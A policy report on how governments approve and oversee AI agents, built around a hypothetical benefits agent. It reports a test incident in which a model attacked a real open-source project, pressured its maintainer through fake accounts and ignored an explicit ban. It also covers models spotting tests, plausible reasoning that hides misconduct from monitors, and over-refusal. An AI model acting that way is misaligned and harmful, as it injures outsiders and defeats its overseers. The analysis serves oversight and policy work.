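### An agent that can stop payments

In this section's invented example, a benefits office manages its cases with software it bought years ago. The vendor adds an AI agent to the software, and a manager switches it on. The agent reads claimants' files, writes to them for missing documents, flags suspected fraud and can suspend payments. One claimant has just moved, so the agent's letter goes to her old address. After two weeks without a reply, the agent treats her silence as a sign of fraud and suspends the payments she uses for rent.

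### San Francisco's ordinance

If this were a San Francisco office, the ordinance would apply only if the agent were surveillance technology. The agent seems to fit the definition in the San Francisco Administrative Code, since the office uses it to process electronic information about identifiable people. The office's actual use counts, as well as the vendor's design, because the definition includes the word "used", which also appears in the City and County of San Francisco's *Surveillance Technology Inventory*. The San Francisco Controller's Office left that word out of its audit, which quoted only "designed, or primarily intended". Under that shorter wording, the manager might successfully argue that the vendor designed the agent to run a benefits programme, not to watch anyone.

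The exemptions give the manager a better argument. The code exempts city databases and "enterprise systems" that hold ordinary business records, and the agent is now part of such a system. Another exemption covers information that people volunteer to get a benefit, but only if the department does not use it "for any other purpose", which might include looking for fraud. Both exemptions would be hard to claim if the agent also searched claimants' social media, because the code lists software designed for that as surveillance technology.

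The Board of Supervisors would decide whether to approve the agent only if the department first concluded that the agent needed approval. Staff answer the city's screening questions before a purchase. A new use can also require approval, but a manager who switches on a new feature isn't buying anything, so the department may never consider whether approval is needed.

This ordinance regulates information about people, so the agent's power to suspend payments does not affect whether it needs a vote. An agent that monitored claimants online might need a vote even if it could not change their payments, while one that read only office files might not need a vote even if it stopped somebody's rent payments.

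### Canada's directive

Canada's directive suits the agent much better because it regulates decisions. Suspending a payment affects a claimant's interests, so it is an administrative decision. The Government of Canada's scope guide also covers software that estimates how likely a transaction is to be fraudulent, and it classifies launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. The agent's fraud flags would therefore be covered even if an officer made every suspension.

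It is less clear that the rules cover the letters. Spotting a blank field is clerical work, but if the agent decides that a bank statement looks odd and asks for three more, it is exercising judgement. The office would have to assess the agent anyway because of the suspensions.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to revise the impact assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes, so the requirement would cover the agent even though it arrived as an update. The department would score the system, and the result would determine who, if anyone, had to approve the launch.

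### The US federal rules

Under the US rules, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a significant decision. When the agent suspends a payment by itself, its output is the only basis. OMB also presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding whether people stay eligible for benefits, detecting fraud or imposing penalties. An official could try to rebut the presumption in writing, but would struggle to name another basis for the suspension.

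The agency would then need to put the seven safeguards in place, but no one outside the agency would have to approve the launch. OMB's definition of risk includes AI that "silently declines to take an action", which would cover an agent that received the claimant's documents and failed to log them.

The memo has an odd gap, however, because its definition of AI excludes automation that only follows rules written by people. If the office replaced the agent with a simple script that suspended payments after two weeks of silence, the memo would not apply, even though the claimant would lose the same rent. Canada's directive would probably cover the script unless the two-week rule came directly from legislation.

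### Four variations

The table covers changes to what the agent does or how the office acquires it. In each case, the agent still reads only ordinary case files.

| Version | San Francisco | Canada | US rules on AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Probably exempt | Covered | High-impact |
| Only drafts | Probably exempt | Covered if an officer relies on the draft to decide | May escape if an official independently reviews the file |
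| Staff build it with a general tool | Probably exempt | Covered | High-impact, if someone reports it |
| Free pilot | Probably exempt | Covered if it affects real claimants | Can skip the seven safeguards |
| Belongs to a contractor | Probably exempt | Unclear | Covered if used on the agency's behalf |

In Canada, an agent that writes a letter after an officer has made a decision is probably outside the directive, while one that summarises the file beforehand is inside it. But an agent set to "draft only" can end up doing more than drafting. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a service agent that was supposed only to draft replies and route cases. During a busy period it started closing cases, because the ticketing system automatically marked them as resolved after certain actions. An assessor would have had to examine the ticketing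 system as well as the agent to catch this.

When staff build the agent themselves, it does not go through any review attached to a purchase. The American and Canadian rules still apply, since both cover systems that an agency develops, but to follow them, the employee who builds the agent has to realise that it counts as a system.

The price makes no difference in San Francisco. Under the federal rules, an agency can skip the safeguards for a certified pilot, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) still tells agencies to list pilots in their inventories. Agencies have to answer the questions about safeguards only for fully deployed high-impact uses. If an office built its agent on a free, open-source language model, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) would only advise it to check the model,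 although the rules on high-impact AI would still apply.

The two main American memos treat a contractor's agent differently. The memo on use covers AI used "by or on behalf of" an agency, but the memo on buying exempts AI that a contractor decides to use on its own. An agency could therefore owe claimants safeguards for an agent it does not know about. Canada's scope guide does not discuss this case, and a department might argue that it had bought a service and was not using a system.

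### When is a human decision independent?

The drafting version is probably the most important of the four, because many agencies would describe their AI this way. The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026) concludes that four uses of AI in federal recruitment are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, helping officials evaluate applicants, checking the paperwork before a job offer, and analysing past recruitment.

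OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches a conclusion, that review, rather than the AI's output, justifies the decision. If staff "in practice ratify AI outputs" without checking the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. Even software that ranks candidates can avoid the high-impact label, as long as the official can trace each score to the adopted criteria and the applicant's own answers.

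OPM wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr complained that agencies had been "overly cautious" and had assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. The government takes 87 days on average to hire someone, against a target of 80. He also pointed out that an HR employee who tries something new risks being accused of misusing AI, while others benefit from the faster hiring.

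OPM's reading is reasonable, and OMB's own memo says AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the decision. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still escape the safeguards. He was most struck by the tools that assess and summarise candidates. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports his view that several other agencies had used similar logic in their AI inventories.

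OPM's condition uses up much of the time the AI is supposed to save. OPM expects the official to consider the whole application, including the AI's summary, and to be able to reach the same result from the source documents. An official who does this properly saves time mainly on finding the relevant lines. Reading less would save more time, but it would also weaken the case for calling the review independent.

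OPM's memo is about hiring, but a benefits office could easily make the same argument. Suppose the agent recommends suspensions and a clerk approves them. A clerk who gets 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is hardly enough for an independent review. With 20 recommendations, the clerk has 24 minutes for each. The same software could therefore be high-impact in one office and not in another, and its status could change when a clerk leaves and the others take on more files. At the short-staffed Agriculture Department, Will reports, Rudolf Rojas wants AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us". If an agent reports back only after suspending a payment, the office has no earlier human decision to rely on.

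Testing and monitoring would show an agency whether its staff really check the AI's work, but these are among the safeguards it no longer has to apply once it decides that a use isn't high-impact. OPM partly fills this gap by calling for sampling and quality checks on some uses. An agency that uses OPM's model form also commits to reconsidering its decision if audits show that the reviews aren't working, but the form is optional.

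### Copilot Studio and the trouble with approving products

The Energy Department was less transparent when it updated its AI inventory in April 2026. It changed two Oak Ridge National Laboratory entries from high-impact to not high-impact, which freed them from the safeguards just as the deadline arrived. One was Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant built into office software. The other was Copilot Studio, which people use to build their own agents. FedScoop reported no reason for the change, and the department did not respond to the publication's request for comment.

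The department may have had a good reason. Perhaps officials checked how staff were using the tools and found nothing that drove a significant decision. The department might also argue that the safeguards did not bind Oak Ridge, because a contractor runs the laboratory and the definition of "agency" in OMB's memo excludes government-owned laboratories that contractors operate. But that argument would apply whatever the impact of the laboratory's tools.

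Neither label suits a tool like Copilot Studio, which one employee might use to build an agent that books meeting rooms and another to build one that screens job applicants. Calling the whole product high-impact would impose unnecessary impact assessments and appeals on the room-booking agent. Calling it not high-impact might be right for every agent that exists today but wrong as soon as an employee builds a riskier one. OMB's memo avoids this problem in principle by classifying uses, not products, and Oak Ridge's entries may have described narrower uses than the product names suggest. If they did not, the department classified the product without knowing which agents employees would build with it.

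The same difficulty affects the exemption for common commercial products, which GSA has copied into its own AI directive. An office suite might start out exempt and lose the exemption as staff build more agents in it, without any new purchase or contract.

### What happens when staff build 100,000 agents?

Reviewing every use separately would solve the Copilot Studio problem, but staff can now create agents much faster than anyone can review them. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, added a tool called Agent Designer to its internal AI platform. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced that all 3 million personnel could build agents without coding experience and share them with their teams. By mid-April, less than five weeks later, they had built more than 103,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000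 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026).

Reviewing every agent for just one hour each would take about 50 people a full year, though most agents probably don't need that long. The department had recorded 1.1 million sessions, or about 11 per agent, so many may have been experiments that their makers soon abandoned. But the session count doesn't show which agents handle something important, and somebody would have to look at them to find out. Approving Agent Designer itself takes only one decision, but the people making that decision know nothing about the 103,000 agents that users will build with it.

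OMB's inventory guidance calls individual reporting of all off-the-shelf AI "impracticable" and lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, unless a particular use is high-impact. Many of these uses are harmless, such as writing first drafts or scheduling internal meetings. But the list also includes "managing or implementing security controls for information systems", which could describe an agent that changes who has access to a network. The Defense Department does not have to file an inventory.

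OMB also encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. This would help with a thousand agents that all summarise meetings, but less with the benefits agent, which might look like another summariser if no one noticed that it could suspend payments.

### Official guidance on agents

Several governments have written guidance specifically for AI agents, but most of it is advice. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) suggests that agencies in New South Wales give each agent one accountable owner, and describes its suggestions for agency policies as "not mandatory". Australia's federal Digital Transformation Agency published an *Agentic AI addendum* to its technical standard for AI in June 2026. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) stressed human oversight and ways to shut systems down safely. According to Digital Watch's *Australia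 issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*, the addendum is best-practice guidance, but the standard's existing requirements still apply.

Canada's guide on agents, also from 2026, does not create a new approval requirement either. It tells departments to check whether the directive on automated decisions applies, to limit each agent's data and tools, and to reassess the risks when the data or tools change. If the directive did not apply to an agent, the department would therefore have the guide's advice but would not have to complete an impact assessment.

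The most cautious advice came from six cybersecurity agencies in different countries. Their joint guidance, published in May 2026, recommended using agents only for defined, low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Six international cybersecurity agencies published guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026). An office that followed this advice would not let an agent read benefit files or suspend payments.

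Oklahoma went further and made approval compulsory. Its *Use of AI Agents and Agentic Systems Standard*, in force since 30 July 2026, covers agents that state agencies buy, build, pilot or use. The state's chief information officer (CIO) classifies each agent before deployment, from level 0 for one that only finds or analyses information to level 5 for one that manages other agents. The level depends on what the agent can do as configured, even if the vendor describes it differently.

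The agency's own staff can approve an agent up to level 2, where it prepares actions for a human to approve. From level 3, where the agent carries out actions itself, the agency's leadership and the CIO must approve it too. The benefits agent would probably be level 4, because it coordinates several steps across files, letters and payments. Any approval covers only the purpose, autonomy, data and tools that the CIO reviewed. If the office had approval for a drafting agent and later wanted the agent to suspend payments, the office would need a new review first, even if it bought nothing.

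The standard would not allow the benefits agent to work as described, even with the CIO's approval. It requires human approval before an agent affects anyone's eligibility for benefits, so a person would have to approve the suspension. The rule on letters is less clear. Agents need human approval to send external communications, but level 3 includes "sending approved communications" with limited human involvement. An agency might conclude that it could approve a standard letter once and let the agent send it to everyone.

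As written, Oklahoma's rule closes most of the gaps in the table. It covers free pilots and agents that staff build themselves. It is less certain to cover a contractor's private use of an agent. The CIO is part of the executive branch, so the state has no equivalent of San Francisco's vote by elected officials.

Agencies had 90 days, until 28 October 2026, to register or suspend agents at level 3 or above that were already running. It is too early to judge compliance. The workload could become a problem, because the CIO must classify even the simplest agents. In a state with 30,000 employees building agents at the Pentagon's rate, the CIO would have about 1,000 to classify in the first five weeks.

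## Can a review before purchase predict how an agent will behave?

A review before purchase can establish what an agent will be able to read, change and send. It is much worse at predicting what the agent will do with those powers, partly because the agency and the vendor keep changing what shapes its behaviour after signing the contract. Testing helps, but in July 2026 an AI agent surprised even the British government's specialist testers by attacking a real software project.

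### What shapes an agent's behaviour

For the clerk's agent that follows up on lapsed food-stall permits, the table lists what its behaviour depends on and how much of that a reviewer can know on the day the agency signs.

| Influence | On the day of purchase | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Known, if the vendor names it | The vendor updates or replaces it |
| Instructions | The vendor may disclose its standard ones | Administrators rewrite them, and clerks make new requests every day |
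| Connected tools | A planned list | An administrator or a vendor's update adds more |
| Permissions | The agency can set them | An administrator can widen them in minutes |
| Data | The agency can choose which databases the agent may read | The contents change with every new file and email |
| Supervising staff | A plan | People leave, and caseloads grow |

A purchase doesn't permanently fix any of these, but the agency controls some of them. For example, it can decide never to give the agent access to the payments system and keep to that decision, whereas it can't control what traders will write in next month's emails or how a future model will respond to them.

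The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes how difficult a task it can solve. An agency that tries out an agent under a low cap may therefore be testing a less capable system than the one its staff later leave running for hours.

### Fast models and slow approvals

Companies release new models much faster than most approvals are completed. If a San Diego department had sent its privacy board the documents for an agent on 28 July 2026, the board would have had 90 days, until 26 October, to respond. If the agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI was testing that July, the documents could have been out of date well before then. AISI published test results for GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, and OpenAI issued safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Sol the same month. Anthropic deployed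 Mythos 5 in June, and by 23 October AISI had also tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

Government approvals and purchases can take much longer than 90 days. San Francisco's drone policy for public works took 13 months to get from the technology committee to the Board, and a Veterans Affairs contract can take two years to award.

Will reports that Natalie Buda Smith, the Library of Congress's director of digital strategy, told a conference in October that AI is "more like a utility than a capital investment" and that many tools had improved dramatically within a year. Approval before acquisition suits capital investments better, because a building or a vehicle changes little after an agency buys it.

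An agency can slow the change by sticking to particular models. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific ones, and Bill Watkins, its director of federal IT management, said this, along with continuous monitoring, lets the agency "trust exactly what these models are going to produce". Keeping one version makes earlier tests more relevant, but the same version can behave differently from one run to the next, and an older version isn't always safer.

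### The British incident

AISI's July test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent tries to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten runs were by Mythos 5, which attempted the challenge 43 times.

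In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. No real-world harm resulted.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme approaches. After similar incidents in its own testing, Anthropic argued that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

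A permit agent probably won't attack a software project, but government offices also give agents tasks that nobody can complete as set, such as clearing a backlog while the database is down. Even AISI's professional testers did not foresee how far their agents would go.

A less thorough tester could easily have missed the problem. At a rate of nine in 43, five runs would show no misconduct about 31% of the time. Detecting rarer failures takes far more tests. If an agent suspends the wrong person's benefits once in 1,000 cases, a trial of 100 cases will miss the error about 90% of the time. An agency would need about 3,000 cases without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. Even then, the result would apply only to the model, instructions and kinds of case in the trial.

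### What changed when AISI replayed the attack

AISI's researchers then replayed the attack on a simulated internet. On long tasks, software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers edited this summary when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section explicitly forbidding the attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

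The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 directly. Once the summary contained about four of the added facts, the model answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. But when they let it resume work, it continued attacking.

This matters to buyers because a vendor can easily demonstrate an agent by asking it what it would do. The clerk could ask whether the permit agent would ever email a trader without approval, get a perfect answer, and still learn little about what the agent does at step 40 of a long task.

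### Models that suspect a test

The team ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges to find out whether the attack was a fluke. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and gives a reason to be careful with each figure.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | When it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles |
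| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | In 24% of runs, it stated that its tools were returning fake results |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | In 89% of runs, it stated that its tools were returning fake results |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | It reached its text limit early in 153 of 200 runs |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | It rarely suspected a test of its conduct (2% of runs) |
| Opus 5 | 1% | It suspected such a test much more often than Mythos 5 |
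| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | It suspected such a test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | It suspected such a test much more often than Mythos 5 |

Attempts rose with each of the three OpenAI models, so an agency that had tested an agent built on GPT-5.5 would have had no warning about GPT-6 Astra. Attempts by Anthropic's models fell after Mythos 5, so an agency that had bought Mythos 5 and refused all updates would have kept the worst model in the test.

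Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell, though, whether Anthropic's newer models did better because they are better behaved or only because they are better at recognising tests. For GPT-6 Astra, the results may overstate bad behaviour, since it might hold back more if it believed the outside world was real. GPT-5.5's clean record is not very reassuring, because a model that stops at an obstacle may carry on once the obstacle is gone.

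All these figures come from cybersecurity challenges, so they don't indicate how often an agent will mishandle a permit. But test awareness also affects other kinds of tests. When AISI tested whether models would continue sabotaging safety research, Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution about those results too, partly because models increasingly recognise tests.

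Agencies should still test agents before buying them, because a bad result is a good reason to reject or restrict an agent. A good result is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe.

### How far can an outsider check the developer?

A buyer who can't test an agent thoroughly might rely on the developer's own safety report. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. It also listed limitations of this argument, including that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

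METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the fuller access to information that Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators. They could therefore judge whether the report's argument was coherent, but could do little to check the evidence behind it.

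Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither. In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, after seeing far more of the company's private data than it had for the October review. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

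Readers of the November study therefore have to trust METR on much of it, as the October reviewers had to trust Anthropic. A city IT office has far less access than METR and usually less expertise. The office also needs to check for more ordinary mistakes, because a model that poses no risk of catastrophe could still write to a claimant's old address and stop the payments she uses for rent.

### Who will check the agent's work?

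Agencies that can't predict how an agent will behave often promise that a person will check what it does. Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department official, called this "untenable" and blamed cuts to staff and contract support. Rojas would let agents run unattended only with minimal privileges, constant monitoring, a strong risk management framework, and a buffer zone between the agency's internal systems and the outside world. Rojas also wanted better AI tools from vendors and favoured national regulation.

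Most of these conditions are about security. They would limit the damage if an agent left its permitted network, but an agent can also do harm within that network. If the permit agent misread expiry dates and emailed 200 traders telling them to close their stalls, every email would be an authorised action on an approved system, and network monitoring would probably show nothing unusual.

Ajay Phogat, the Customs and Border Protection adviser who wanted to keep humans in the loop, compared deploying AI to giving a gun to a child, where the adult is "still responsible for the consequences". This is a good argument about who should take the blame, but keeping humans in the loop also requires staff. If a council approves an agent on condition that clerks check its work, it is assuming that enough clerks will be available, which may no longer be true after next year's budget.

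More staff would not completely solve the problem, because they may rely on the agent's account of what it did. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by asserting, on poor evidence, that the target was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's automated monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning made the misconduct look acceptable, and a hurried clerk could make the same mistake. A log of the agent's actions kept by separate software would be better evidence than the agent's explanation.

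### What a review can settle anyway

A review before purchase is still useful because some protections work without anyone predicting how the model will behave. If AISI had blocked internet access, Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer, however it reasoned. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

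A city could apply the same principle to the permit agent by deciding before purchase that it may read only the permit database and the business register, and that it may send reminders but not cancel permits or handle payments. As long as the software enforced those limits, they would hold for GPT-5.6 Sol and any model that replaced it.

The city could also require a log of every record the agent opens and every message it sends. AISI found its problem through this kind of monitoring. The first sign was unusual traffic, and staff contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. A log can't undo an email, but it can help staff stop a problem before it continues for weeks.

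Forbidden tasks also need to be in writing. AISI's testers had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In the replay, an explicit ban cut the attacks from 25 out of 25 to 3 out of 25. A 12% failure rate would still be far too high for a ban on cancelling permits, so it is safer to give the agent an account that cannot cancel them.

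The office is buying the agent to save work, but each of these limits leaves something for a clerk to do. The limits also can't prevent poor judgement within the permitted area. An agent allowed to send reminders can send wrong ones, and the office can only reduce the harm, perhaps by capping how many go out in a day.

The limits also last only until somebody changes the settings. GSA's seven-day notice rule covers changes that a contractor identifies, so it would not require notice if the agency's own administrator gave the agent the power to cancel permits.

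## What changes would make approval work for agents, and what would they cost?

An approval rule would work better for AI agents if agencies had to seek a review whenever they gave an agent new powers, even if they bought nothing. The agent's accounts should also stay switched off until the review is complete. Oklahoma already has part of such a system, but most of the other changes are only proposals. They would take staff time and delay some useful work. They also wouldn't settle who decides what a government may do with an agent, a central question in Anthropic's court case with the Pentagon.

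### Review powers as well as purchases

A review triggered by spending misses free trials, vendors' updates and agents that staff build themselves. Oklahoma's standard avoids this because the state's chief information officer must classify each agent by what it can do. A city could more simply require a review whenever an agent gains the power to change a record, send a message outside the office or spend money.

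It is easier to check what an agent can do than what an office uses it for. An office can say that a tool for screening job applicants only summarises their applications, but the tool's account settings show whether it can send rejection letters. A rule based only on what an agent can do would miss one that recommends benefit suspensions to a clerk who approves them all. The rule therefore also needs to cover high-impact uses, as the federal memo on AI use does.

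The main obstacle is the number of agents, since Pentagon staff built more than 103,000 in under five weeks. A quick registration could be enough for most agents, but someone might then register a dangerous one as harmless. Software that checks each agent's permissions could catch some of those mistakes.

The PREPARED for AI Act, which Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced in June 2024, would have required federal agencies to assess and classify an AI system's risks before buying or using it. A budget director could not have withdrawn the law by memo, as one can with the current federal rules. But agencies would still have classified their own systems, as the Energy Department did when it relabelled Copilot Studio.

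A Senate committee approved the bill in July 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended the following January. Its sponsors, Senators Peters and Tillis, also requested the review of AI purchases that GAO published in April 2026. Both are due to leave the Senate in January 2027, so a new version would need new sponsors.

### Approvals that reopen or expire

Oklahoma requires a new review when an agent's purpose, autonomy, data or tools change. This addresses the risk that an administrator will quietly widen an agent's powers, as long as someone compares the agent's current settings with the approved ones.

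A new model is harder to deal with because it may change the agent's behaviour without changing its powers. GSA's contract clause gives agencies time to test a replacement model before the switch. Zava recommends that private buyers copy this structure, because advance notice that a model will be retired is not enough without a chance to test its replacement.

The US military has a stricter rule. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), a presidential memo in June 2026 required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that warfighters depend on. So a government can demand a say over model changes. But the rule seems meant to keep models available in a conflict, and it could also delay a vendor that wanted to add a safeguard.

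If every new model required a full new approval, some agencies would never have a current approval, because a 90-day review can't keep up with a vendor that releases a model every two months. Delay can also keep a worse model in service, as it would have with Mythos 5. A more practical rule would require the approver to review changes to an agent's powers but let a new model go live once it passes the agency's own tests. Those tests could catch a model that gets familiar cases wrong, though they can't prove that it is safe.

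Approvals could also expire, perhaps after a year, and to renew one the department would have to show that the agent is still worth running. Officials on Project Linchpin, the Army's AI infrastructure programme, told GAO that developing a system for five years and then maintaining it does not suit AI. An expiry date works only if the agent's access ends automatically on that day. Denver's plate readers kept running after the council rejected the contract extension.

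### Build the limits into the account system

An approval could list which systems the permit agent may read and which it may change. The office that issues computer accounts could then refuse to create one for the agent without an approval number, and give the account only the permissions on the list. This would catch agents that are free or built by staff, which a block on payment would miss.

A payment block would still help with ordinary purchases, such as Homeland Security's purchases of phone location data. Officials would need an override for emergencies, but the software could record who used it and end the access after seven days, the limit San Francisco sets for emergency surveillance.

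This system has a serious gap, because an agent can work through an employee's own account. If a clerk connects an agent to her work email, the account office may see only the clerk. The block also checks only that an approval exists, so it will let an agent through even if the reviewer spent just five minutes on the form. Tight permissions also make an agent less useful. If it cannot mark a permit as renewed, a clerk has to do that 200 times.

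### An enforcer outside the agency

Someone outside the department should compare its agents with its approvals. San Francisco's Controller is a good candidate, because the city's Administrative Code gives the office access to every department's documents, records and other property. That power should extend to an agent's settings and logs. The Controller's auditors could then take their list of agents from the account system instead of relying on departments to declare their own tools.

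An auditor needs staff and a secure mandate, and politicians can take away both. San Francisco's supervisors have already made surveillance audits much less frequent.

A right to sue lets residents act when the auditor doesn't. The ACLU's model bill would let them sue without a waiting period, while the federal memo on AI use gives the public no such right. One objection is that a city may end up paying lawyers to argue about late paperwork. A compromise would keep San Francisco's 30-day chance to correct a late report but allow an immediate suit if an agent has acted without approval, because a corrected form won't help a claimant who has already lost her rent money.

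### Should an agent refuse an unlawful order?

Permissions can't separate lawful from unlawful uses of the same power. An agent with access to tax records could use them for an audit or to find something embarrassing about the mayor's opponent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents in high-stakes settings, including government, should refuse to break the law even when users order them to. The laws covered would include core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

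A large illegal government operation now needs many people, and some of them may refuse, tell a journalist or worry about going to prison. If obedient agents replace those people, the official giving the orders no longer has to persuade anyone. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen". Governments could guard against them by refusing to deploy an agent until its developer shows that it follows the law.

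Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate statutes into code, which is very difficult for a word like "reasonable". Current models can read the statutes themselves, so developers could train them to consider whether an action is legal before taking it.

But training a model to obey a rule does not guarantee that it will. Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack even after the British researchers explicitly forbade it. An agent may also lack the facts it needs to apply the rule. A request to match names against addresses looks innocent if the agent hasn't been told that the names came from a protest.

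Refusals can obstruct legitimate work too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Those refusals came from general safety rules, but an agent too cautious about the law could cause similar trouble. The developer's view of an unsettled legal question would also affect every agency that used the model.

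The proposal comes from legal scholars, and neither Oklahoma's standard nor the federal memos require it. Even a perfect version would stop only unlawful acts, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over uses that might be legal.

### Can a vendor set the limits?

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then set a deadline of 27 February 2026, and Anthropic refused. That day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The department later labeled the company a supply chain risk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern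 District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The government argues that military decisions belong to officials who answer to voters, and that a supplier should not have a veto over them. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A restriction could also cause trouble during an operation if the company and a commander read it differently.

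Defending Anthropic's limits, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that the company understood how its models fail. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". He also offered to help the department switch suppliers.

The reliability argument resembles a manufacturer's warning about a product, and the department could check it by testing. The surveillance argument raises a question of public policy, which a company has no special authority to settle. The answer "all lawful uses" doesn't settle it either if the complaint is that the law permits too much. Congress could ban or allow both uses for every vendor at once. ACLU and CDT (2026) supported Anthropic in court with a brief about how much data the department and other agencies collect and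 the danger of applying AI to it.

The contract terms were a weak safeguard. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude. The national security version recorded risk scores for prompts, but the company had no access to them. The department could also change suppliers. Constantin reports that by September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's products. Still, the dispute brought both uses into public debate, which the federal memos could not have done because they exempt national security systems.

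The courts have disagreed about the punishment. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She accepted that the department may choose its vendors, but not that it may impose sweeping penalties on one for its views. After 18 months of vetting, the department had given Anthropic a top secret clearance with both restrictions in place.

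On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, 2–1, a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different law. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces the limits in its own contract is not the kind of risk the law covers.

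On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

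If the September ruling stands, a vendor that insists on limits risks losing much more than one sale. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns of greater uncertainty for contractors. Vendors may respond by placing fewer restrictions on agencies, which would then have to rely more on their own approvals.

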